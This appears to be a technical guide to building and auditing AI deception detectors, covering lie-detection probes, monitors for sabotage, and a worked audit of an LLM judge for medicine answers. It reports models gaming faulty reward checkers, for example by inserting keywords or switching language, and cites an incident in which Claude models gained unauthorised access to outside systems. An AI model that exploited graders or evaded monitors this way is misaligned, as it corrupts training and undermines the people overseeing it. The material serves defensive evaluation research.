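Many deception probes learn from instruction pairs. The developer presents the same statement as the model's response after two different instructions, one to pretend to be an honest person and the other to pretend to be a deceptive one. The probe learns to identify the instruction from the model's activations. Its input excludes the last five tokens of the response, so "The blue whale is the…" ends before it becomes true or false.

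Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 of these probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instruction pair, the statements, the layer and the tokens used. The choice of instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variance in performance, the layer for 2.7% and the statements for 2.5%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair accounted for 71.0%. These shares depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor, but a developer of such a probe should work on the instructions before collecting more statements.

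They also wrote pairs of instructions for 16 types of deception. For concealment, for example, the honest instruction is to be transparent about the basis for claims, and the deceptive one is to hide how the model knows things or omit relevant context. They tested the probes on ten datasets of models' own responses.

| Probe | Average AUC | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard instruction pair | 0.689 | |
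| Best single probe, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 | 0.032 |
| Best targeted probe for each dataset, chosen in hindsight | 0.797 | 0.108 |

The gain of 0.108 is an upper bound because the researchers ran every targeted probe on each dataset and reported the highest score. A developer without labelled lies from the same setting can't choose a probe this way. The highest of several noisy measurements also tends to be too high. If 16 probes were equally good and their measured AUCs varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.03, the best would appear about 0.05 better than it was. Many of the real probes gave closely correlated scores, which reduces this effect, but one dataset had only 54 responses, which increases it. About 30% of the average gain came from a single dataset, on which the standard probe scored 0.374, worse than guessing, and the best targeted probe scored 0.697.

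A fairer test is to choose the probe in advance. The researchers had a model produce responses that did or didn't involve each type of deception, then tested the matching probe on them. It ranked in the top three for 8 of the 16 types, compared with about three types expected by chance, and beat the standard probe for 12. Knowing the type of deception helps, but these results don't establish the researchers' conclusion that the ceiling is achievable. The test responses also came from instructions to deceive, much like the training examples.

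Natarajan and colleagues claim that instruction pairs capture the intent to deceive rather than the content of the response, because changing the statements made so little difference. But both halves of a pair contain the same statement, so its content cancels out whatever the topic. This explains the 2.5% but doesn't show that the remaining difference is intent. The halves also differ in the role the model plays, and the standard probe often flagged harmless fiction. It also flagged a truthful answer from a model instructed to protect Boeing's reputation.

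### What earlier probes confused with lying

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier linear probes that differ mainly in their training data. They had three language models answer 1,486 questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once as a character with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant. One could object that an actor isn't lying, but the user receives the same misinformation either way.

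In the first test, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed by recognising the character's prompt. In the second, both answers followed the character's prompt. Three further tests set truth against another feature:

- **Likelihood:** The model has been playing a game that rewards wrong answers, so a wrong answer is now the more probable one.
- **The character's belief:** The model plays Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, but the prompt leaves it free to disagree with her.
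- **Compliance:** The model must give 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer is in round brackets and the wrong one is in square brackets.

The table gives AUCs on Llama 3.3 70B for four of the earlier probes, an adapted version of a fifth, and the researchers' own.

| Contrast in the training data | Own prompts | Same prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
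| True statements after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a motive to tell the truth or to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Instructed lies and honest answers, then "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict information in the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
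| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| The same, plus questions where obeying means lying (new probe) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The scores of the instruction-pair probe and the "Did you lie?" probe both fell below 0.5 when the two answers followed the same prompt. In their training data, the prompt predicted the label, so they could learn to recognise prompts that call for lying. The probe trained on answers that repeat or contradict the prompt lacked this cue because both answers in each pair shared a prompt. Its score barely changed.

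Instruction pairs probably explain the confusion with likelihood too. A true statement is expected after an instruction to be honest but surprising after an instruction to be dishonest, so the pairs also contrast expected text with unexpected text.

Some probes confuse what a character believes with what the assistant believes because none of the earlier training sets separated the two. A probe trained on those sets could learn either, and some happened to learn the assistant's belief, which is the correct target.

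Every earlier probe in the table scored below 0.5 on compliance. When a user asks for a fact, a false statement disobeys the request, and so does an answer that contradicts information in the prompt. In an instruction pair, the true statement labelled "deceptive" disobeys the instruction to be dishonest. In all three kinds of data, then, the examples labelled as lies were also the disobedient ones. This doesn't explain the score of the "Did you lie?" probe, whose training lies followed instructions. von Klinski and colleagues suggest that training models to be honest may itself link dishonesty with disobedience in their activations.

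The remedy was to add questions where obeying the prompt means lying. For example, the prompt tells the model always to answer "No", and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The model can then obey by lying ("No") or disobey by answering honestly ("Yes"). Adding such questions on the topics already in the training data raised the AUC on the compliance test from 0.105 to 1.000. When both answers were given under the same prompt, the AUC rose from 0.885 to 0.975. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) had similarly used negated statements to cancel features whose link with truth reverses under negation.

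The perfect scores are weak evidence, because the researchers designed the new examples to remove these confusions. The results on characters are better evidence, because the training data contained no characters. But on Gemma 3 27B, the new probe's AUC under the same prompt was only 0.693 for a wizard from the Harry Potter books. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.990 on the three special tests but only 0.171 when both answers followed the same prompt, so there must be other confusions that these tests don't cover.

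A developer can plan the contrasts with a small grid. For example, the true statement could be that a drug's usual dose is 50 mg, and the false one that it is 500 mg.

| | Instruction to tell the truth | Instruction to lie |
|---|---|---|
| **"50 mg" (true)** | Obeys | Disobeys |
| **"500 mg" (false)** | Disobeys | Obeys |

Ordinary instruction pairs use only the top row, and comparisons of instructed lies with honest answers use only the two cells marked "Obeys". With equal numbers in all four cells, the true and false sets contain the same mix of prompts and the same share of obedient responses, so neither the prompt nor obedience contributes to the difference between their averages.

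### Lies that nobody asked for

Like planted errors, instructed lies may be easier to detect than ones that arise naturally. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports overall AUCs of 0.94 for a detector on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.98 on Llama 3.3 70B. The detector separated instructed lies from truthful responses almost perfectly, but at its working threshold it flagged only 9% of the smaller model's spontaneous lies and 2% of the larger one's. According to the paper, this isn't strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the missed lies were subtle. A developer would still want to know about them, and couldn't learn of them from the overall AUC alone.

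In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) fine-tuned models to conceal something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and kept only the cases where the model's written reasoning showed that it held the belief. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest answers. The median for an instruction-pair probe fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on these cases, and the median for the "Did you lie?" probe fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

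### Doing something and mentioning it

Other monitors read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. This reasoning may mention sabotage because the model is attempting it, refusing to take part in it, or reading a document that describes it. If the training data contrasts sabotage only with ordinary work, a monitor can score well by flagging any mention of sabotage.

*OwlSight* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counts an example as positive only if the target behaviour substantively shapes what the model thinks or does. Recognising, mentioning, refusing or merely planning the behaviour does not count. A concrete step towards sabotage does count, even if the attempt fails. Half of the 1,000 positive examples of sabotage are failed attempts, which prevents a monitor from flagging only successful ones.

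Hard negatives are the examples that fall just short of the line. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of a hypothetical monitor that recognises ordinary reasoning perfectly but flags every boundary example.

| Target behaviour | Training examples | Boundary examples | Accuracy without drawing the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | 2,000 | 500 | 75% |
| Giving in to a suggested answer (broad description) | 1,000 | 250 | 75% |
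| Exploiting flaws in how a task is graded | 1,444 | 216 | 85% |
| Deception | 1,348 | 44 | 97% |

For deception, a monitor that never learned to tell positives from boundary examples would lose only three percentage points. The 44 examples probably come from just 22 pieces of reasoning, since each piece appears with both a specific and a broad description of the target. The line is also harder to draw for deception, because developing a concrete misleading strategy already counts as deception. Labellers therefore need a written rule for how concrete a plan must be to count as a positive rather than a boundary example.

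Yan and colleagues also pair the same reasoning with different targets, so the right verdict can change while the text stays the same. A monitor can't judge such pairs correctly by learning that some texts look suspicious.

Suppose a developer wants to monitor an AI agent that manages prescriptions, and the target is changing a dose without approval. The examples might include:

| What the agent's reasoning and actions show | Correct verdict |
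|---|---|
| It changes the dose without approval | Alarm |
| It tries to change the dose but lacks access | Alarm |
| It notices that it could change the dose and decides not to | No alarm |
| It quotes the rule against unapproved changes | No alarm |
| It changes the dose after a pharmacist approves | No alarm |

### One general detector or several targeted ones

Natarajan and colleagues advise organisations to decide which kinds of deception worry them most and build a probe for each. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, instead trained general detectors on 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of data. In most of the transcripts, the user asks a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" The data includes all four combinations of honest and dishonest first answers and replies, so neither the first answer nor the word "Yes" alone reveals whether the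 reply is a lie. The researchers also balanced the labels and controlled for length and number of messages. Where a model had written the final responses, they added some it had not written, so that a probe couldn't use who wrote a response as a shortcut.

Their best probes achieved an AUC of 0.987 at detecting agents that were secretly pursuing a side task, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agents' actions. In another test, two fine-tuned models denied having a particular hidden goal, but only one was lying. A probe told them apart with an AUC of 0.995, although Cooney and colleagues had found that probes performed poorly on models of this kind.

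These results make a general detector look much more promising than the gain of 0.032 did, but they don't settle the question. Hollinsworth and colleagues used more complex probes as well as more data. When they varied the amount of data, they took equal numbers of examples from all 28 families, so that improvement reflects more examples rather than more variety. Variety alone may not be enough, since the median balanced accuracy of an instruction-pair probe fell from 0.84 to 0.81 when Cooney and colleagues trained it on the more varied data from the targeted-probe study. None of these experiments compared a large general detector with targeted ones trained on as much data.

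The general detector is meant to catch only statements that the model believes to be false, not evasion or misleading omissions, which are among the 16 types in the targeted study. The researchers also still tailored the follow-up question to each agent environment, because less specific questions caused false alarms in long episodes.

Running many targeted detectors together increases false alarms. If 16 probes each flag 1% of honest responses, and their false alarms are independent, about 15% of honest responses will trigger at least one alarm (1 − 0.99¹⁶). To keep the total near 1%, each probe could flag only about 0.06% of honest responses, and it would then miss more lies.

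A sensible approach is to start with a general detector, test it separately on each feared type of deception, and add a targeted probe only where it fails. For a model that answers questions about medicines, the general detector might catch false doses but miss an answer that deliberately leaves out a dangerous interaction. The targeted probe would need examples of deliberate omission, along with honest answers that leave out an interaction because it is irrelevant or because the model doesn't know about it. Without those honest answers, the probe could learn to flag short answers.

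## Auditing a finished foil set

Once a foil set is finished, its builder still has to find out what a score on it means. Suppose a judge that grades answers about medicines is tested on 400 wrong answers. Some contain a miscalculated dose, some cite a leaflet that doesn't support the claim, and some omit a warning the patient needs. The judge catches 380 of the 400, or 95%. The seven steps below test how far a developer can rely on that figure.

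### 1. State the claim

"The judge is 95% accurate" is too vague to audit without knowing which errors the figure covers. Suppose the developer instead wants to claim that the judge catches at least 90% of the errors the company's current model makes when answering patients, so pharmacists need to read only the answers the judge rejects. This claim can be tested because it specifies a model, a use and a threshold.

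The claim covers only missed errors. One about false rejections would need its own test on acceptable answers.

### 2. Count the foils of each type

To learn which errors the model makes, pharmacists read randomly chosen answers from it until they find 40 wrong ones. Ten contain arithmetic errors, ten citation errors and twenty omissions.

| Type of error | Foils | Caught | Catch rate | Share of real errors |
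|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 340 | 337 | 99% | 25% |
| Citation | 40 | 36 | 90% | 25% |
| Omission | 20 | 7 | 35% | 50% |
| All | 400 | 380 | 95% | |

Weighting each catch rate by that error type's share of real errors gives 0.25 × 99% + 0.25 × 90% + 0.5 × 35%, or about 65%. In use, the judge would miss about one error in three, compared with one in twenty on the foil set. The overall foil score is higher because 85% of the foils are arithmetic errors, which a program could plant easily.

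The pharmacists' sample has to include answers the judge accepts. If the developer counted only the errors the judge caught, omissions would seem to make up 27% of errors instead of half, and the estimated catch rate would be 79%.

Counting also shows whether there are enough foils of each type. If a judge's true miss rate is m, it catches all of n independent foils with probability (1 − m)ⁿ, which is 5% when n is 30 and m is 9.5%. A judge that misses none of 30 foils could therefore still have a miss rate of nearly 10%, at 95% confidence. Lowering this limit to 5% requires 59 foils with no misses, and lowering it to 1% requires 299. When there are no misses, the limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of foils.

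When the judge misses some foils, a standard binomial calculation gives the limits on its miss rate. Here the miss rate is between 0.2% and 2.6% for arithmetic, 3% and 24% for citations, and 41% and 85% for omissions. The set therefore gives a precise estimate for arithmetic but a very rough one for omissions, the most common error. The uncertainty about omissions alone means the judge could catch anywhere from 55% to 77% of errors in use.

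These limits assume that the foils are independent examples of their type. If the builder made all 20 omissions by deleting the same warning about alcohol, the results would show how the judge treats that warning but very little about how it treats omissions in general.

### 3. Recheck the labels

If 5% of the foils in a set are mislabelled, a perfect judge will accept those foils and appear to miss 5% of errors. In this set that would be 20 foils, the same number this judge accepted. It is therefore impossible to tell from the score alone whether the judge is flawed or the foils are mislabelled.

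The best place to start is with the foils that strong evaluators accept, because mislabelled ones collect there. In RTLReviewBench, six faulty pairs out of 120 produced half of the apparent misses. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) looked at programs that passed a weak set of tests but failed a much larger one. Of 2,821 such programs, only about 48% were actually wrong. Answer keys can also cause correct answers to be labelled wrong. *Checking the Checkers* describes a study that collected a model's "wrong" answers to use as bad labels, and 16.4% of those answers turned out to be correct.

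Judges tend to make the same mistakes, so a vote among several strong ones may not settle a doubtful case. *Checking the Checkers* found that nine leading judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. Even if five judges accept a foil, a person should read it before anyone changes its label.

In the worked case, a pharmacist rereads the 20 accepted foils, mixed with others so that the judge's verdicts aren't obvious. Five of the omissions turn out to be acceptable answers, because the missing warning didn't apply to that patient. Removing them raises the catch rate for omissions from 7 of 20 to 7 of 15.

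Rechecking only the foils that the judge accepted biases its score upward, because this can raise the score but never lower it. Some of the foils it "caught" may be acceptable answers that it falsely rejected, so the pharmacist also rereads the seven caught omissions and finds one that is acceptable. The judge has therefore caught 6 of 14 omissions, or 43%. A random sample of 60 of the other 373 caught foils contains no labelling mistakes, so the mistake rate among the 373 is probably below 5%. The estimated catch rate in use is now 69%.

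### 4. Run blind baselines

The developer next trains a small classifier on part of the set, giving it the answers without the questions, and tests it on the rest. The classifier can't check a dose because the patient's weight appears only in the question, yet it identifies most of the arithmetic foils. Something in their wording or numbers must distinguish them from correct answers, so the judge may have scored 99% on arithmetic without checking the calculations.

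### 5. Measure which features separate foils from correct answers

To find the cue, the developer lists features of the answers and compares how often each appears in foils and in correct answers. The method of Movva and colleagues can suggest features that nobody thought to list. Here the cue is rounding. The program that planted the arithmetic errors changed digits at random, so most of its foils recommend doses such as 47.3 mg, while the correct answers nearly always give round numbers.

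| Arithmetic foils | Number | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| With an unrounded dose | 300 | 300 |
| With a round dose | 40 | 37 |

The judge could have rejected 300 of the 340 calculations without checking the arithmetic, because their doses were not round. Only the 40 with round doses give clear evidence of whether it catches arithmetic errors, and it caught 37 of them (92.5%). The smaller sample also widens the margin of error, since three misses in 40 would fit a miss rate anywhere between 2% and 20%. Using 92.5% as the catch rate for arithmetic errors lowers the estimated catch rate for all errors in use to 67%.

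Deleting a warning also shortens an answer, but this judge can't be relying much on length, or it would have caught more of the omissions.

### 6. Test on foils from another source

All 400 foils are planted errors, and the judge may do worse on natural ones. The 40 errors that the pharmacists found in the model's own answers were not used to build the set, so the developer now runs the judge on them. It catches 9 of the 10 arithmetic errors, 5 of the 10 citation errors and 8 of the 20 omissions, or 55% overall. The 95% confidence interval is 38% to 71%, which includes the estimate of 67% but not the claimed 90%.

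The gap is largest for citation errors, where the judge caught 90% of the planted ones and half of the natural ones. A difference this large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. The five misses explain it. The planted errors cite a leaflet for a different drug, while the natural ones cite the right leaflet for a claim it doesn't contain. The set needs a separate row for this second kind of error.

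A search for natural errors can also miss some. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but overlooked a batch of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first filter flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

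Checking that a search finds the known cases is a good habit, and a developer can do the same by hiding known errors among the answers that pharmacists read. But four cases are too few to show much, because by the formula in step 2, a search that finds all four could still be missing up to 53% of similar cases. Anthropic also knew about all four when it designed the wider scan, which may have made them easier to find than unknown ones.

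### 7. Report results by type

The final report gives each type its own row, with the foils that still count as evidence after the earlier steps.

| Type of error | Usable foils | Missed | Miss rate (95% limits) | Natural errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, round dose | 40 | 3 | 8% (2–20%) | 1 of 10 |
| Citation of the wrong leaflet | 40 | 4 | 10% (3–24%) | None in the sample |
| Citation of the right leaflet for a claim it lacks | 0 | – | Unknown | 5 of 10 |
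| Omission | 14 | 8 | 57% (29–82%) | 12 of 20 |

Of the original 400 foils, 94 remain. A reader can use this table to recalculate the overall rate for a different mix of errors, which was not possible from the original 95% alone. The false rejection rate, broken down by question topic, should appear beside the table.

### Ranking the gaps

An audit usually finds more problems than a developer can fix at once. The developer can reasonably rank them by expected harm, which is how often the error occurs, times how often the judge misses it, times how much damage a missed error does.

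Out of 1,000 errors in use, the judge would miss about 286 omissions and 19 arithmetic errors. The arithmetic errors would still take priority if pharmacists consider a wrong dose 20 times as harmful as a missing warning, because they would then count as much as about 375 omissions.

That ranking is uncertain. Within the plausible range of the miss rate for arithmetic, arithmetic errors could count the same as 80 omissions or the same as 1,000. The developer should collect more arithmetic foils with round doses before redesigning the judge around them. For omissions, even the lowest plausible miss rate is 29%, so work on the judge can begin now. The second kind of citation error has no foils, and a few dozen would show whether it matters.

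### Gaps in a judge that trains a model

The ranking changes if the judge will train a model rather than only check its answers, because the model may learn to produce the errors the judge accepts.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied this by adding faults, one at a time, to a reliable checker. They trained two language models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract decimals. With the working checker, both models improved from about 20% correct to about 90%.

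| Fault in the checker | Effect on the model's true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reverses some verdicts at random | Rises more slowly, usually to a similar level |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Rises more slowly, to a similar level |
| Accepts answers that are close to correct | Rises, then stalls |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Rises, then stalls |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapses to nearly zero |

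False rejections did little lasting harm, even when the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to add repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then continued to learn arithmetic.

The two keywords had different effects because models picked up different habits in using them. A model rewarded for "Certainly" added the word to the start of its answer and mostly still did the sum properly, while a model rewarded for "python" wrote what looked like a program and made up its output.

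Egashira and colleagues measure this with what they call conditional advantage. For each question, they subtract the average true score from the true score of each answer, then average these differences over all answers that contain the keyword. If the result is negative, answers with the keyword tend to be worse than the model's other answers. Phrases that were common before training and had a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. Common phrases with a positive conditional advantage tended to stall progress. Rare phrases with a negative one died out because the model seldom produced them.

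The checker's initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly. When the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer, either too high or too low, it accepted fewer wrong answers than when it accepted both, but the results were worse. The researchers suggest that a one-sided fault steadily pushes the model in one direction.

Zhang's study, which preregistered its main analyses, suggests that ordinary faults can be much less harmful. Zhang trained two versions of a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, on 250 programming tasks. One version earned rewards for passing each task's original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing about 100 extra ones. After 400 steps, the version trained with the extra tests scored only 0.2 points higher on new tasks, and the statistical upper limit on its advantage was 0.75 points. But the weak tests inflated the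 training reward by 8.4 points, so a developer watching only the reward would have overestimated the model's progress.

The two studies may disagree less than they seem to. Adding "python" worked on every question, so the model could learn to do it every time. Each wrong program in Zhang's study passed because of a gap in one task's tests, and the same mistake would not help on other tasks. The share of rewarded programs that were wrong also didn't grow after the first steps, which suggests that the model had not learned a trick. However, the models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and a larger one trained for longer might learn one.

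An experiment by Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, supports this explanation. They trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one earned 0 and "I don't know" earned 0.5. One grader accepted 35% of wrong answers, with no pattern to which ones. After training, it accepted over 80% of a model's wrong answers to the training questions but only about 35% of those to new questions. The models had memorised individual mistakes that the grader accepted, which didn't help them on new questions.

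Mistakes about a whole category did spread. To teach models to abstain when unsure, Yue and Vance made a judge that accepted only answers it considered more than 98% likely to be correct. It rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave that answer a probability of 96%. The 750 training questions included 12 about the capitals of former states that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly, and the judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, Llama refused to name 98% of the 187 former capitals it had known that were not in the training data. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it answered 94% of the refused questions correctly.

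The 12 verdicts were enough to cause this. When the researchers used a less strict grader and changed only those 12 verdicts by hand, Llama refused 5% of the former capitals with all 12 answers accepted and 90% with all 12 rejected. A majority vote of five judges didn't help, because it rejected nearly the same answers. The problem also didn't show up in the model's overall accuracy or abstention rate.

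False rejections did more harm here than Egashira and colleagues found, probably because their models could get around the faulty rule. A model can answer in another format or language, but it can't change what a question is about. Saying "I don't know" also guaranteed half a point. Egashira and colleagues note that a model can't improve on a subject where the checker rejects everything.

These results suggest that the developer should prioritize omissions if the medicines judge will be used to train a model. Leaving out warnings is a single habit that would get past the judge on almost any question, whereas the arithmetic errors it misses may have little in common. The developer can check this before training by sampling several answers to each question and counting how often each error the judge accepts appears. Zhang did this with 16 samples per task, and the results predicted which tasks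 would later reward wrong programs (a rank correlation of 0.80). The developer should also look for topics on which the judge rejects most good answers, such as drugs that are no longer sold, because the trained model may stop answering questions about them.

Occasional reliable checks during training can limit the damage. When Egashira and colleagues used the correct checker for one step in ten, models that would have stalled mostly recovered. To prevent a collapse, they had to use it at every second step, which would be expensive if it meant paying a pharmacist to do the checking.

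### Would a worse judge have scored lower?

An auditor can agree with a conclusion and still find the evidence for it weak. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) used eight numbered claims to argue that its models posed little risk of catastrophe through misalignment, the pursuit of aims that their developers did not intend. The first was that the models were unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, published an outside assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

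Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models had limited abilities, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

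The developer of the medicines judge can ask the same question about the original foil set. A judge that accepted every omission would have caught 373 of the 400 foils, or 93%, two points less than the real judge. It would have met a pass mark of 90%, yet caught fewer than half of all errors in use. The developer can test for this problem by making the judge worse on purpose, for example by deleting the instruction to look for missing warnings, and checking whether the reported results change noticeably.

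Auditors also need access to the underlying data. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic also shared extensive non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning. The reviews covered different risks, so the difference in access may not explain the difference in findings. Still, nobody could have found the unrounded doses in the medicines set from a table of scores. An outside auditor of a foil set should get every foil, its label and the judge's verdict on it.

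### When to retire foils

A foil set can become misleading even if neither it nor the judge changes. Suppose the company releases a better model whose errors are 10% arithmetic, 20% citation and 70% omission. With the catch rates from step 5, the same judge would catch 57% of errors in use instead of 67%. Errors of each type may also be harder to spot in the new model's output. *Checking the Checkers* cites a verifier that rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger one's.

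The developer should therefore have pharmacists read a new random sample of answers whenever the model changes substantially. If only the mix of errors has changed, new weights are enough. If the judge misses natural errors far more often than foils of the same type, those foils need replacing.

A foil set can also become too easy as judges improve. If two judges both catch all 40 citation foils, either could still have a miss rate of up to 7%, and the set can't show which is better. Harder foils would separate them better. Foils that may have entered a judge's training data should no longer count towards its score, so it is worth keeping some unpublished.

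Before switching, the developer should run the same judge on the old and new sets. If it scores 95% on the old set and 70% on the new one, a later judge that scores 75% on the new set is an improvement, although anyone comparing that score with last year's 95% would think it was worse. Most retired foils are still useful for checking whether an update has accidentally broken the judge. A new version that suddenly accepts doses of 47.3 mg is probably broken, and running the 300 easy arithmetic foils would show that within minutes.
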